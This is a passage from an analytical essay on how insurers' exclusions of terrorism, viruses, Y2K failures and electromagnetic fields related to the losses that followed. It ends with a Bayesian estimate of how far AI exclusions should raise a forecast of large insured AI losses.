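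Chicago's quote was also higher than the others in the table. Those come from GAO, which heard them from companies and brokers and could not check each one.

| Buyer | Cover | Yearly premium | Rate on line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's two airports | $150 million | $6.95 million | 4.6% |
| Buyer of a large property | $300 million | $6 million | 2% |
| Owner of several midwestern airports | $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
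| East Coast developer | $75 million | $1.125 million | 1.5% |
| Midwestern shopping mall | $100 million | $750,000 | 0.75% |

Knorr was asking Congress to act, so he had reason to pick a dramatic case. But some firms accepted even higher rates. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan describe one that paid $900,000 for $9 million of cover, a rate of 10%. They thought the probability this implied was unrealistic.

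Some buyers had no real choice, because banks required terrorism cover on mortgaged buildings and a borrower without it could be in default. The shopping mall's lender bought the $100 million policy itself and demanded that the owners repay the premium, until a court temporarily stopped it. A customer in that position may pay far more than it thinks the risk justifies, so even a price that buyers accept may not reflect anyone's estimate of how likely a loss is.

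### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on terms that do not differ materially from those for other losses. Customers may decline the cover. The Act does not set the price, although state rules on premiums may limit it.

In return, the federal government pays part of the losses from any attack that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism, once the industry's total for the year passes $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, until the combined total reaches $100 billion. For example, an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums that loses $700 million in a certified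 attack pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government pays the other $400 million and may recover some of it later through a surcharge on policyholders.

The original terms were more generous to insurers. In 2005, the government's share was 90% and the deductible was 15% of premiums, though the Act then covered only attacks carried out on behalf of foreign interests.

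Prices fell quickly once the Act was in force. In early 2003, terrorism cover added about 10% to the cost of a property policy, and between 20% and 30% of businesses bought it. By the third quarter of 2004, it added a median of about 3.5%, according to figures from the broker Aon that Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan cite. A Marsh survey put the share of businesses buying cover at about 45%, and an Aon survey put it at about 57%.

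The federal government issued alerts about possible attacks during 2004, which helped persuade businesses to buy terrorism insurance. The price fell even as official warnings and demand increased, which is hard to explain if the price mainly followed the threat. Federal money explains the fall better, because it reduced both what an insurer expected to pay and the capital it needed. Two further years without an attack may also have reassured insurers, and property insurance in general was getting cheaper.

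The Act also makes insurers' later behaviour harder to interpret. An insurer that sells terrorism cover today may do so because the law requires it to offer that cover. Its price is still informative, but only about the part of the loss that the government would not cover.

### Premiums and losses since 2003

The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers, excluding captives, collected about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025. That is between 1% and 2% of all premiums in the lines the Act covers. The federal programme paid nothing over the same period, because no Treasury Secretary had certified any act of terrorism as of late September 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

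Terrorism still caused some insured losses. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, for example, killed three people, but the Treasury did not certify it. The law does not allow certification if property and casualty losses are below $5 million, so this record omits small attacks. But the uncertified losses must have been far below $64 billion, because insurers facing a loss of even a few billion dollars would have pressed hard for certification and federal money.

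The premiums were not all profit, because insurers also had to pay for expenses, reinsurance and capital. The comparison also doesn't prove that they charged too much. They collected about $2.8 billion a year, enough to pay for a repeat of September 11 about once every 21 years without federal help. If such attacks happened once every 21 years on average, there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing none in 25 years.

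Congress has extended the programme four times, and the current extension expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026, the House passed another by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The Senate passed its own version without opposition on September 28. Both would extend the programme by seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The extension was still unresolved in early December, when a terrorism insurance bill appeared on the House's list for December 8 (Newsroom America, 2026, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*). Insurers support the extension. After more than two decades without a certified attack, they still don't want to carry the whole risk, which suggests that they worry more about the size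 of a possible loss than its frequency.

### Was the danger smaller than insurers feared?

The record is strong evidence against the most alarming reading of the 2001 prices. Knorr said that several other major airports had received similar quotes. If ten such airports each had an independent 1-in-22 chance per year of a full-limit terrorism claim, the chance of no such claim at any of them in 25 years would be less than 1 in 100,000. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000 instead, it would be about 78%.

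The calculation depends heavily on the risks to the ten airports being independent. If a single campaign would have struck all ten or none, they count as one case, and 25 years without an attack have a 31% chance even at an annual risk of 1 in 22. The truth was presumably somewhere between full independence and one shared risk, since the September 11 attackers hit several targets on one morning but not every target they might have chosen.

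Insurers' defenders can also say that few losses do not prove the risk was low. After 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport screening, reinforced cockpit doors and intelligence, and it would be unfair to blame an underwriter in October 2001 for not pricing in measures that did not exist yet. Losses were also low partly because of luck. A passenger's bomb failed to explode properly on a flight to Detroit in December 2009, and a car bomb in Times Square failed the following May. Had either worked, many people would have died, although an attack on one aircraft or one street would probably have cost insurers far less than September 11.

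Insurers also feared attacks of other kinds. The modelling firm Risk Management Solutions estimated that large anthrax attacks on New York could cost insurers between $30 billion and $90 billion. Nothing like that has happened, but we can't infer much from 25 years about an event that might happen once in several centuries.

This defence is fair to the underwriters, but it does not make their withdrawal a better forecast. A loss forecast has to account for how governments and businesses will respond to the danger, and a shock that drives insurers out of a market usually leads everyone else to take precautions. The 2001 exclusions also added little information, because the attack that prompted them was already public knowledge. If insurers abandon AI cover after a large AI disaster, forecasters should learn much more from the disaster than from the withdrawal.

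## Did virus exclusions foresee the pandemic?

American insurers had wording available to exclude viruses from property policies more than 13 years before COVID-19 closed their customers' businesses. Unlike the terrorism exclusions of 2001, this exclusion came before the large losses, so it is the best evidence that exclusions show foresight. But the Insurance Services Office drafted it after a smaller outbreak, gave no probability or date, and was mainly worried about disputed claims. Some insurers also kept selling disease cover until 2020.

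### Claims from the SARS outbreak

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a business loses while it can't operate. It usually comes with a property policy and pays only if something, such as a fire, has physically damaged the property. Some hotels in Asia had bought an extension that also covered losses from infectious disease, and they claimed under it when SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, spread through Hong Kong in 2003.

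The hotel group Mandarin Oriental (2003) announced in October that its insurers would pay $16 million. Its chief financial officer added that the group could not keep the same scope of cover when its policies renewed on July 1. The insurers had therefore reduced the group's cover within months of the SARS outbreak, before they finished paying for it.

Ten other Hong Kong hotels and developers claimed HK$300 million, about US$40 million, from six insurers. The insurers paid half and disputed the rest. The policies covered only a "notifiable" disease, and the hotels wanted to count losses from February 2003, when hospitals first told the health department about SARS cases. According to InsureReinsure, a judge ruled in 2010 that the cover began on March 27, 2003, when reporting the disease became compulsory.

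Clyde & Co's *Hong Kong Insurance Update* (2012) explains that most disease extensions on sale by then either defined "notifiable" or listed the diseases they covered. A list leaves out any disease that doctors haven't discovered yet, so it protects the insurer from new diseases without anyone having to predict them. In South China Morning Post's *Insurers may not cover business losses related to Hong Kong’s shutdown orders*, an insurance executive said that nobody in Hong Kong would offer such cover after SARS. That seems exaggerated, given the extensions Clyde & Co described.

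### What ISO wrote in 2006

On July 6, 2006, ISO told insurers that it had filed a new property endorsement, CP 01 40. *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006), the circular announcing it, includes the endorsement's full text. The endorsement excludes loss from any virus, bacterium or other microorganism that can make people ill. It applies to property damage, lost income and closures ordered by the authorities. Like ISO's AI forms, it has no threshold, so it removes coverage for a single spoiled delivery as well as for a pandemic.

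The circular's first example is spoiled milk, and the others include SARS, avian flu, legionella and anthrax. ISO mentions pandemics in only one sentence, saying that "the specter of pandemic or hitherto unorthodox transmission of infectious material" could lead to claims for losses that property policies were never meant to cover. ISO was predicting what policyholders would argue if a pandemic came, and didn't say that one was likely.

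The rest of ISO's reasoning was legal. Property policies already excluded pollution, including contaminants, but some courts read that exclusion narrowly. A customer could also argue that a virus on a countertop was property damage. ISO had recently written exclusions for mould and silica dust, and thought naming a specific hazard reduced disputes.

The American Association of Insurance Services (AAIS), which also drafts policy forms, filed a similar exclusion later that year. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that AAIS had developed it because of a possible avian flu pandemic, so its link to a pandemic is much more direct. According to the Manhattan Institute, the avian flu virus, H5N1, killed dozens of people a year in Asia but did not spread easily between people. The AAIS exclusion was still useful in 2020 because it applied to every virus, including those nobody had anticipated.

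### What could anyone have inferred in 2006?

Flu pandemics had struck in 1918, 1957 and 1968. Someone who knew only those dates could have assumed a 3% chance per year, which gives a 35% chance of another pandemic within 14 years. ISO's circular was no reason to raise or lower that estimate, because ISO would have had the same worry about disputed claims if the yearly chance had been 1% or 10%.

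A flu pandemic arrived in 2009, but governments didn't close most businesses, and insurers didn't face a wave of business interruption claims like the one in 2020. Someone who read the 2006 exclusions as a forecast of a pandemic would have been right within three years, but would have known nothing about the size or date of the 2020 losses.

Those losses came largely from government orders. In his November 2020 testimony to Congress, *Insuring against a Pandemic*, John Doyle, the Marsh chief executive who later objected to broad AI exclusions, attributed the downturn to "concerted actions from governments" to limit social contact (Doyle, 2020). ISO deserves some credit, because CP 01 40 expressly applies to cover for such orders. But the circular describes the costs of replacing contaminated goods, cleaning buildings and losing income in the meantime, not a government closing every restaurant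 in the country.

Many insurers didn't act as if they expected a pandemic in other parts of their business. Hiscox, for example, had a virus exclusion in the policy it sold to an Ohio nail salon, but a company in the same group sold policies in Britain that could pay when restrictions after an outbreak left a business unable to use its premises. The group's view of the next pandemic can't explain the difference, because a pandemic would reach both countries.

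Even Mandarin Oriental, whose insurers had reduced its cover in 2003, had American policies in 2020 that covered contagious disease. The group claimed for four hotels, and its estimate of the loss grew from $69 million to more than $220 million. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that a judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024.

On February 7, 2020, ISO released two optional endorsements that gave limited cover for business closures ordered because of the coronavirus, according to PropertyCasualty360's *ISO provides business interruption endorsement in response to coronavirus* (2020). One also applied when the authorities closed bus, rail or ferry lines, Verisk explained. Within weeks, authorities across the United States were ordering businesses to close.

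ISO supplied no estimates of what claims would cost, and insurers that wanted to sell the cover had to file the forms themselves. ISO's release of the forms therefore doesn't show that it thought the cover was safe to sell, just as the 2006 exclusion doesn't show that it thought a pandemic was close.

### Who had the exclusion in 2020?

Most American insurers had adopted virus exclusions by the time of the pandemic. In 2020, the NAIC collected data on nearly eight million policies with business interruption cover. About 83% excluded viruses or pandemics, but more than a million did not. About 98% required physical loss or damage for a payout.

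Washington State's insurance commissioner reviewed sample notices from 84 insurers and insurance groups, which together had more than 194,000 policies. The vast majority of the policies excluded viruses or pandemics, but 15 insurers offered limited cover by endorsement, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Commissioner Says Most Business Insurance Policies Exclude Pandemic, Virus Coverage* (2020).

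Insurers probably lost very few customers by adding the virus exclusion in 2007. Those whose policies required physical damage already believed that they didn't cover a pandemic, so the exclusion only stated this more clearly. Its wide adoption is therefore weak evidence of how likely insurers thought a pandemic was.

### How much did the exclusion help insurers in court?

Many policyholders sued, and a University of Pennsylvania group led by the law professor Tom Baker tracked the cases. At first, the exclusion seemed to make a great difference. The table shows how judges had ruled by October 29, 2020, on insurers' requests to dismiss cases at the start, according to *Virus exclusions* (Baker, 2021).

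| | Judge dismissed the case | Judge let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Policy had a virus exclusion | 24 | 5 |
| Policy had no virus exclusion | 7 | 9 |

Insurers won 83% of these rulings when the policy had the exclusion and 44% when it didn't. Small differences in wording could also matter. One New Hampshire hotel group had policies from several insurers. Most of the policies excluded "microorganisms" without mentioning viruses, and the trial court ruled against the insurers that wrote them. It ruled for Axis, whose exclusion included the word "virus".

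The gap then narrowed, because judges increasingly held that a closed restaurant had suffered no physical loss or damage. ACCC (2021), a preliminary count presented to insurance lawyers, found that insurers had won 86.2% of 484 decisions by July 2021. The law firm SDV, which represents policyholders, later reviewed more than 600 decisions. Insurers had won over 90% of them, and 85% of those where the policy had no virus exclusion.

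Higher courts mostly sided with insurers. By early 2022, insurers had won every appeal decided on its merits, according to Hinshaw's *COVID-19 Coverage Litigation*. Phelps Dunbar, another law firm, later listed 17 states, including New Hampshire, whose top courts had ruled for insurers, and only Vermont's as having ruled for policyholders. North Carolina's Supreme Court gave policyholders another rare win in December 2024, Patti (2024) reported in *Insurance Litigation Week In Review*.

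If insurers without the exclusion still won 85% of the time, ISO's supposed foresight saved the industry less than it first appeared. But the comparison probably understates the clause's effect, because some businesses must have read the exclusion and decided not to sue. Baker also points out that the clause discouraged policyholders from arguing that the virus had physically damaged their premises, since that argument would have made the exclusion apply. Judges therefore heard weaker versions of the physical-damage argument than they otherwise might have.

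Knutsen and Stempel (2021) argue in *Infected Judgment* that the courts got it wrong. They say insurers campaigned against coverage before most claims arrived and too many judges hurried to agree. If they are right, an insurer in 2006 had even less reason to rely on the physical-damage requirement alone, since it couldn't have known that judges would be so favourable. This supports the view that ISO had a legal motive for the exclusion, but it isn't evidence of what ISO thought about pandemics.

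### Why British insurers had to pay

Many British policies had extensions that covered business interruption without physical damage. One common type paid for losses from a notifiable disease within a set distance of the premises, typically 25 miles. Another paid when a public authority prevented the business from using its premises. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' treatment of customers, brought a test case to find out whether such clauses covered the pandemic. The case affected about 700 policies from over 60 insurers and up to 370,000 policyholders, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021).

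The main dispute was about cause. Suppose the country had 10,000 COVID-19 cases when the government closed cafés, and one case was within 25 miles of a particular café. The insurers argued that the government would have closed the café without that case, so the case hadn't caused the loss. But the same is true of each of the other 9,999 cases, so by that reasoning no case caused the closure. The UK Supreme Court held in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) that every case up to the date of the closure was an equally effective cause, so a single case within the radius was enough to show causation.

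The insurers also argued for smaller payments. Policies measured a loss by comparing the café's income with what it would have earned without the insured event, and the insurers said that even without a local case, the café would have lost most of its customers to the national pandemic. The court told them to compare the café's income with what it would have earned in a year without a pandemic.

An insurer that sold 25-mile cover probably had local outbreaks in mind, such as a case of legionella at a nearby hotel. Because such outbreaks are separate events, an insurer can cover thousands of businesses against them. Under the ruling, one national event triggered the clause almost everywhere at once. These insurers seem not to have noticed this accumulation risk in their policies, even though SARS had led to claims under a 25-mile clause in Hong Kong.

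By March 2023, insurers had accepted 43,027 claims. They had paid £1.41 billion in final settlements and £295 million in interim payments, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). That is about £45,000 for each business that had received money. The figures leave out the largest commercial contracts, so insurers paid more in total.

In 2026, almost six years after the first lockdown, insurers still didn't know exactly what their disease clauses had cost them. Some disputes were still going on, including one over whether insurers could deduct the wages that the government had paid to furloughed staff. Policyholders' representatives had asked the FCA to stop insurers from rejecting claims as too late, but Browne Jacobson's *Covid-19 business interruption claims* reports that in January 2026 the FCA declined to intervene further.

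### A loss too large to insure

Doyle told Congress that insurers would pay tens of billions of dollars for COVID-19, while the economic damage reached trillions of dollars in the United States alone. If insurers paid, for example, $50 billion of $5 trillion in damage, they would have borne 1% of it. Insurers' losses were a very poor measure of how bad the pandemic was.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group for insurers, estimated early in the pandemic that firms with 100 or fewer employees could lose between $220 billion and $383 billion a month. All the country's home, car and business insurers together had a surplus of about $800 billion to pay every future claim, according to APCIA's *Insurance Perspective on COVID-19*. Covering those losses in full would have used up the surplus in two to four months. APCIA was arguing against making insurers pay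 for losses they hadn't agreed to cover, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate. But even if the losses had been a quarter of the lower figure, the surplus would have run out in about 15 months.

An insurer has good reason to exclude a shared loss on this scale whether it expects a pandemic every 30 years or every 300, so the exclusion was consistent with a belief that pandemics were rare.

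### The pandemic cover that few businesses bought

Some insurers did sell pandemic cover. In May 2018, Marsh launched PathogenRX, a policy that compensated American businesses for losses from outbreaks. Munich Re provided the insurance and Metabiota modelled the risk, according to Insurance Journal's *New Marsh Coverage Protects Businesses From Pandemic Losses* (2018). Marsh's *PathogenRX fact sheet* noted that companies previously had few ways to protect themselves.

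Doyle said that pandemic insurance had existed for a long time but that businesses rarely bought it because it was expensive and a pandemic seemed unlikely. Customers were reluctant to insure against something that "hasn't occurred in decades, or that seems theoretical".

When demand is this weak, we can infer very little from an exclusion. If customers would pay almost nothing for pandemic cover, *W* in the earlier rule (*pL + c > W*) is close to zero, and the insurer excludes pandemics at practically any value of *p*.

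Weak demand also distorts the price of cover that insurers do offer. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million a year on modelling and staff for a pandemic product, and each policy has an expected loss of $100,000. With 100 buyers, it can break even by charging each $110,000. With two buyers, it would have to charge each $600,000. An observer who assumed that price equalled the expected loss would think a pandemic six times as likely as the insurer did. In practice, the insurer would probably lose money for a while and then withdraw the product, so there would be no price to observe.

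The Wimbledon tennis tournament was an exception. It bought pandemic cover after SARS and paid around £1.5 million a year for 17 years, according to an estimate from the data company GlobalData, reported by Insurance Journal (2020). GlobalData expected a payout of about £114 million for the cancelled 2020 tournament. The organisers' accounts later showed £174 million in insurance money so far, according to Tennishead's *Pandemic scares helped Wimbledon to balance the books*.

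If the larger payout was close to the policy's limit, the rate on line was

*£1.5 million ÷ £174 million = 0.86%, or about 1 in 116*.

With the smaller payout, it was about 1 in 76. An insurer that hoped to make a profit must have thought a pandemic cancellation less likely than that in any one year. If the premium also covered other causes of cancellation, the insurer's estimate was lower still. Even at odds of 1 in 116 to 1 in 76 a year, the chance of at least one such cancellation in 17 years was only 14% to 20%. The insurers' single large loss on this policy doesn't show that their estimate was wrong.

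Wimbledon's pandemic cover and ISO's exclusion both came after the SARS outbreak. Insurers sold the cover to Wimbledon, which would pay for it every year, and excluded it from the policies of businesses that mostly wouldn't. Customers' willingness to pay explains this better than any change in insurers' forecasts.

### Exclusions after 2020

By November 2020, many insurers had begun to exclude communicable disease from policies that had not excluded it before. Doyle said that many were reducing or withdrawing business interruption cover "regardless of pricing and terms". After heavy losses, insurers were also adding the same exclusions to event cancellation policies. Workers' compensation insurers have no right to exclude occupational illness, so they had to keep covering some pandemic risk.

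These exclusions are much weaker evidence of foresight than the one from 2006. An underwriter who added a disease exclusion in the autumn of 2020 was responding to a pandemic that had already begun. The exclusion could still suggest that insurers expected another pandemic soon, but they had plenty of other reasons to add it. They had just learned that British courts could read a disease clause far more widely than insurers had intended, and they had thousands of unresolved claims. Marsh's clients alone had made more than 11,000 business interruption claims.

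The amount of event cancellation cover on offer fell by 25% over two years, and Doyle said the decline had started in 2019, before COVID-19 was known. Storms, shootings and poor profits can also make insurers cut back on events, so the early decline doesn't show that they foresaw the pandemic.

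## How often did an exclusion come before a large loss?

In three of five documented episodes, insurers wrote an exclusion before they had suffered a large loss of that kind. A large loss followed only one of these exclusions, the American virus exclusion of 2006. The other two excluded year 2000 computer failures and electromagnetic fields, and the losses insurers feared have not occurred. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that insurers can exclude a risk that then costs them very little.

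### Why the famous cases mislead

People compare AI with cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics because each of those cost insurers billions of dollars. Cases chosen for their large losses can't show how often a large loss follows an exclusion. Suppose insurers exclude 100 new risks, and five of them later cause a large loss. Lawyers and historians write mostly about those five, so someone who studied only the famous cases would think a large loss always follows an exclusion, when the actual rate is 5%.

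Forgotten exclusions aren't hard to find. PropertyCasualty360's *CGL Endorsements* (2008) lists one for the professional liability of website designers a few lines from forms for terrorism and year 2000 problems, but nobody seems to cite the website exclusion as a forecast of large losses.

### What the year 2000 exclusions removed

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. ISO responded with optional exclusions for several kinds of policy. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin* explains that the property exclusion covered losses from any computer's failure to handle dates, even if the computer belonged to someone else. The exclusion also applied to the cost of repairing the computers.

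FindLaw gives the example of a grocer that rents space in another company's freezer. If a date error switched off the freezer, the grocer's property policy wouldn't pay for the spoiled food. The grocer could sue the freezer company, but that company's liability policy might have an exclusion too.

The liability forms resembled today's AI forms. One of them, CG 21 61, excluded injury and damage from a business's products and finished work if they arose "directly or indirectly out of" date problems, according to Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (1997).

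An ISO spokesperson said every state had approved some of ISO's commercial Year 2000 exclusions by April 1999, according to GAO's *State Insurance Regulators Face Challenges in Determining Industry Readiness* (1999). Some states attached conditions. In *Year 2000 Exclusion Endorsements* (1998), the Kansas Insurance Department told insurers to assess each customer individually and not to apply exclusions to those that had shown their systems were ready. FindLaw says regulators were generally more cautious about the liability exclusions than the property ones, though the Texas Department of Insurance accepted ISO's liability forms but not its commercial property form.

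Insurers then used the forms selectively. GAO found that some insurers left them out because a court might treat an exclusion as evidence that the ordinary policy covered year 2000 losses. One insurer said it had lost customers to a rival that sold coverage without the exclusion.

### What insurers feared

The research firm Conning said Y2K claims could "easily surpass" those from Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake (quoted in *Y2K Risks on Several Fronts*, Business Insurance, August 1998). Those two disasters had cost insurers about $28 billion.

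The following summer, the actuarial firm Milliman & Robertson estimated that American insurers would pay $15 billion to $35 billion. *Y2k Costs Estimated at $15 to $35 Billion* (Myles, 1999) gives a breakdown in which legal costs are $5 billion to $10 billion, and most of the rest is for claims under general liability, directors' and officers', business interruption and professional policies. Myles nevertheless describes the whole amount as the cost of fighting over coverage in court. The actuaries said they had rejected "doomsday" scenarios.

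Some underwriters said they worried about losses on many policies at once. Andreas Graham of Hiscox told Insurance Times that one big catastrophe would be easier to cope with than "thousands of events that would trigger most policies". He pointed out that an insurer with 2,000 policies of $1 million each could lose $2 billion. Eleven Lloyd's syndicates said they definitely expected to pay claims.

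But insurers were also afraid of policyholders' lawyers. FindLaw's *The Year 2000 Computer Challenge to the Insurance Industry* says that corporate policyholders had already recovered billions of dollars for asbestos and environmental problems, and that their law firms saw insurers as a source of money for computer repairs. Insurers told regulators that businesses should bear the cost of failing to prepare because the problem was foreseeable and fixable. An insurer could believe this without expecting many computers to fail.

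A few insurers sold year 2000 cover separately, at high prices. Fidelity bought a $100 million policy for $75 million, according to *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance* (James, 2025). That price doesn't necessarily imply a 75% chance of a full-limit claim, because some of these products refunded part of the premium if losses were low, which made them closer to a savings account than to ordinary insurance. AIG, the first company to offer such cover, withdrew its product in 1998 because of adverse selection, which one of its executives described as "getting desperate people."

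### What losses followed

Very few claims followed insurers' year 2000 exclusions. In February 2000, S&P said insurers had reported a "nominal" amount of claims and that it had changed no insurer's rating because of the date problem, according to Insurance Journal's *Y2K Bug Had Less Impact Than Expected* (2000). American insurers paid $4.3 billion for catastrophes that year, the second-lowest total in a decade, and Insurance Services Office (2001) attributed the claims to 24 natural disasters. That total covers property damage, so it would not include lawsuits. Missouri's guidance on year 2000 exclusions no longer applied from October 2000, according to a note on the Missouri Department of Insurance's *Year 2000 (Y2K) Coverage and Endorsements* (1999).

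S&P's only real concern was that businesses wanted insurers to reimburse them for Y2K repairs. The businesses relied on "sue and labor" clauses, under which an insurer pays a customer's costs of preventing an insured loss. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Y2K sue and labour claims* counted nine major American cases, including a $400 million claim by the telephone company GTE.

American organisations had spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs. If courts had made insurers refund 15% of that, insurers would have owed about $15 billion, the bottom of Milliman & Robertson's range, even if no computer had failed. A federal appeals court rejected GTE's claim in 2004, Insurance Journal reported. Judge Chertoff wrote in *GTE Corporation v. Allendale Mutual Insurance Company* that the lower court had relied on exclusions for design defects and for faults inherent in the property, both of which were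 ordinary exclusions.

### Did repairs prevent the losses?

If repairs prevented the losses, insurers may have judged the danger correctly. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the spending on repairs was necessary. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) also said that repairs had averted significant disruption. Both bodies had spent at least the previous year urging people to make those repairs.

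The economist John Quiggin disagrees. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, accepts that repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence is the countries and businesses that did little. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems, yet it had no serious failures. Small businesses that hadn't prepared also reopened in January with few problems. (Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, so he too was defending an earlier position.)

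The Senate committee offered several explanations for why so few Y2K failures were seen abroad. Countries that started late could copy American methods and tools, and many did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Others turned their computers' clocks back or switched to manual operation. Quiggin replies that copying couldn't have helped much if engineers needed to check vast numbers of individual devices. Companies also had little reason to report failures they fixed quickly, so nobody knows how many there were.

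One of the committee's own findings supports Quiggin. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. The difference arose because the first estimate was wrong, not because of repairs.

Repairs probably do more to explain why many old billing and payroll systems kept working than why Milliman & Robertson's actuaries were so far off. The firm published its estimate in June 1999, after businesses had been repairing their systems for several years. The actuaries could take most of that work into account and still expected at least $15 billion of losses. They did not allow for new legislation, and a law Congress passed in July 1999 to discourage year 2000 lawsuits may have prevented some claims.

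In fairness, the insurers had no similar event to learn from. Thomas (2017), who led Deloitte's international year 2000 services, recalls how hard it was to be sure that nobody had overlooked something vital.

### Electromagnetic fields

In the 1990s, insurers also worried that electromagnetic fields from power lines, electrical equipment and later mobile phones might cause cancer. Wickman (1997) wrote in *Latent claims* that insurers and reinsurers seemed to fear these illnesses could cost more than asbestos. Mapfre's reinsurance magazine said liability insurers were constantly trying to predict the next disease of this kind. Among their customers, 96% of risk managers at utilities called the fields an overriding concern, according to *Utilities feel weight of burden caused by EMF fears*.

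Few insurers acted on the fear of health claims against phone makers. Canadian Underwriter's *Cellular Risk* (2010) found only one public refusal to cover such claims, announced in 1999 by a Lloyd's syndicate called Stirling. A Canadian broadcaster had reported that about 60% of underwriters refused this cover, but the magazine found no public statement to support the figure. A broker at Marsh said that a few underwriters used exclusions, most of them negotiable.

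In 2015, Lloyd's developed a clause that excludes liability for claims arising "directly or indirectly" from electromagnetic fields or radio waves, according to the Reinsurance Association of America's *Non Ionizing Radiation*. Lloyd's had said in 2010 that insurers were unlikely to have to pay, given the scientific evidence at the time, which counts against reading the clause as a sign of new danger.

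No large loss has followed. Most studies have found no link between phones and brain tumours. In *Murray v. Motorola Inc* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals noted that no American court had ever let a jury hear a claim that phone radiation caused a brain tumour. Insurers still had some costs, because appeals courts in Texas and Louisiana made them defend phone companies against such lawsuits. In 2007, an Alaska court also upheld a worker's compensation claim over radio-frequency exposure.

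This outcome is less certain than that of the year 2000 problem, whose deadline has passed. Some cancers take decades to develop, so scientists could still find a link.

### The five episodes together

The table dates each episode from the exclusions that insurers adopted most widely or announced most publicly. A "large" loss is an insured loss in the billions of dollars.

| Risk | Date of exclusion | Had a large loss already occurred? | Did a regulator demand the change? | Losses that followed, as of December 2026 |
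|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 failures | 1997–98 | No | No | Very few claims |
| Electromagnetic fields | 1999 (one syndicate) and 2015 (Lloyd's clause) | No | No | Legal costs and a few small claims |
| Terrorism | 2001–02 | Yes, September 11 | No | No comparable attack in the United States |
| Viruses and bacteria | 2006 | No, only smaller losses from SARS | No | COVID-19, which cost insurers tens of billions of dollars |
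| Silent cyber | 2019 | Yes, NotPetya | Yes | Ransomware claims, mostly on cyber policies, but no single event on the scale insurers feared |

Insurers acted after a large loss in two cases and before any large loss had occurred in three. In one of those three, a large loss followed 14 years later. Cyber was the only case in which a regulator demanded the change.

One in three is an imprecise estimate because it rests on only three cases. If they were random draws, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 91%. They also aren't random draws. People remember the pandemic because it was a disaster and the year 2000 problem because the predicted disaster didn't happen, so both extremes are more likely to enter the sample than a risk that caused moderate losses.

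The count also depends on the dates chosen. If the cyber episode began with the London virus clauses of 2001, four exclusions came before any large loss, and large losses followed two of them.

Asbestos and pollution are serious omissions from this sample, since both cost insurers billions. If insurers excluded either before most of those claims arrived, the share of exclusions that preceded a large loss would rise. Nanotechnology is also missing. PFAS is too recent to judge, and Covington's *Insurance Recovery UK & EMEA* (2026) still advises companies that expect PFAS claims to look for their old liability policies. A fair sample would cover every exclusion ISO wrote for a new hazard in, say, the 1990s, including the one for website designers, and would follow each for 20 years.

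### Do exclusions follow losses or precede them?

In these cases, insurers usually reacted to public information, even when the exclusion came before a large loss. The virus exclusion followed SARS, the phone exclusions followed years of lawsuits and disputed studies, and the year 2000 exclusions followed widely published warnings about a known deadline. Insurers could have written all three without private knowledge of how large the losses would be. The AI exclusions belong in this group because insurers began filing them after a rise in lawsuits but before any AI failure had cost them billions.

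The table contains three large losses: September 11, NotPetya and COVID-19. Insurers had widely excluded the risk in advance only for COVID-19, and only in some countries. A forecaster who relied on exclusions would have missed the other two losses and worried about two risks that have so far cost insurers little.

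## How far should a forecaster update, and about which losses?

A forecaster who puts the chance of a very large insured AI loss at 5% could reasonably raise it to about 6% because of the exclusions. The update is small because insurers had many other reasons to exclude AI, so they are only slightly more likely to do it if such a loss is coming. Public court records are better evidence about lawsuits than anything insurers do, and insurance terms are almost no evidence about a catastrophe that threatens society.

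### The calculation

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The hypothesis here is that within five years, AI losses with a shared cause will cost insurers more than $10 billion. The prior odds are the odds the forecaster gave this hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A forecaster who starts at 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, has prior odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

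Now suppose the probability that insurers widely exclude AI is 0.9 if the loss is coming and 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 19, a probability of 7.3%.

The same calculation works with whole numbers. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the loss occurs in 50, and insurers exclude AI in 45 of those. Insurers also exclude AI in 570 of the 950 futures without the loss. A forecaster who has seen the exclusions must therefore be in one of 615 futures, and the loss occurs in 45 of them.

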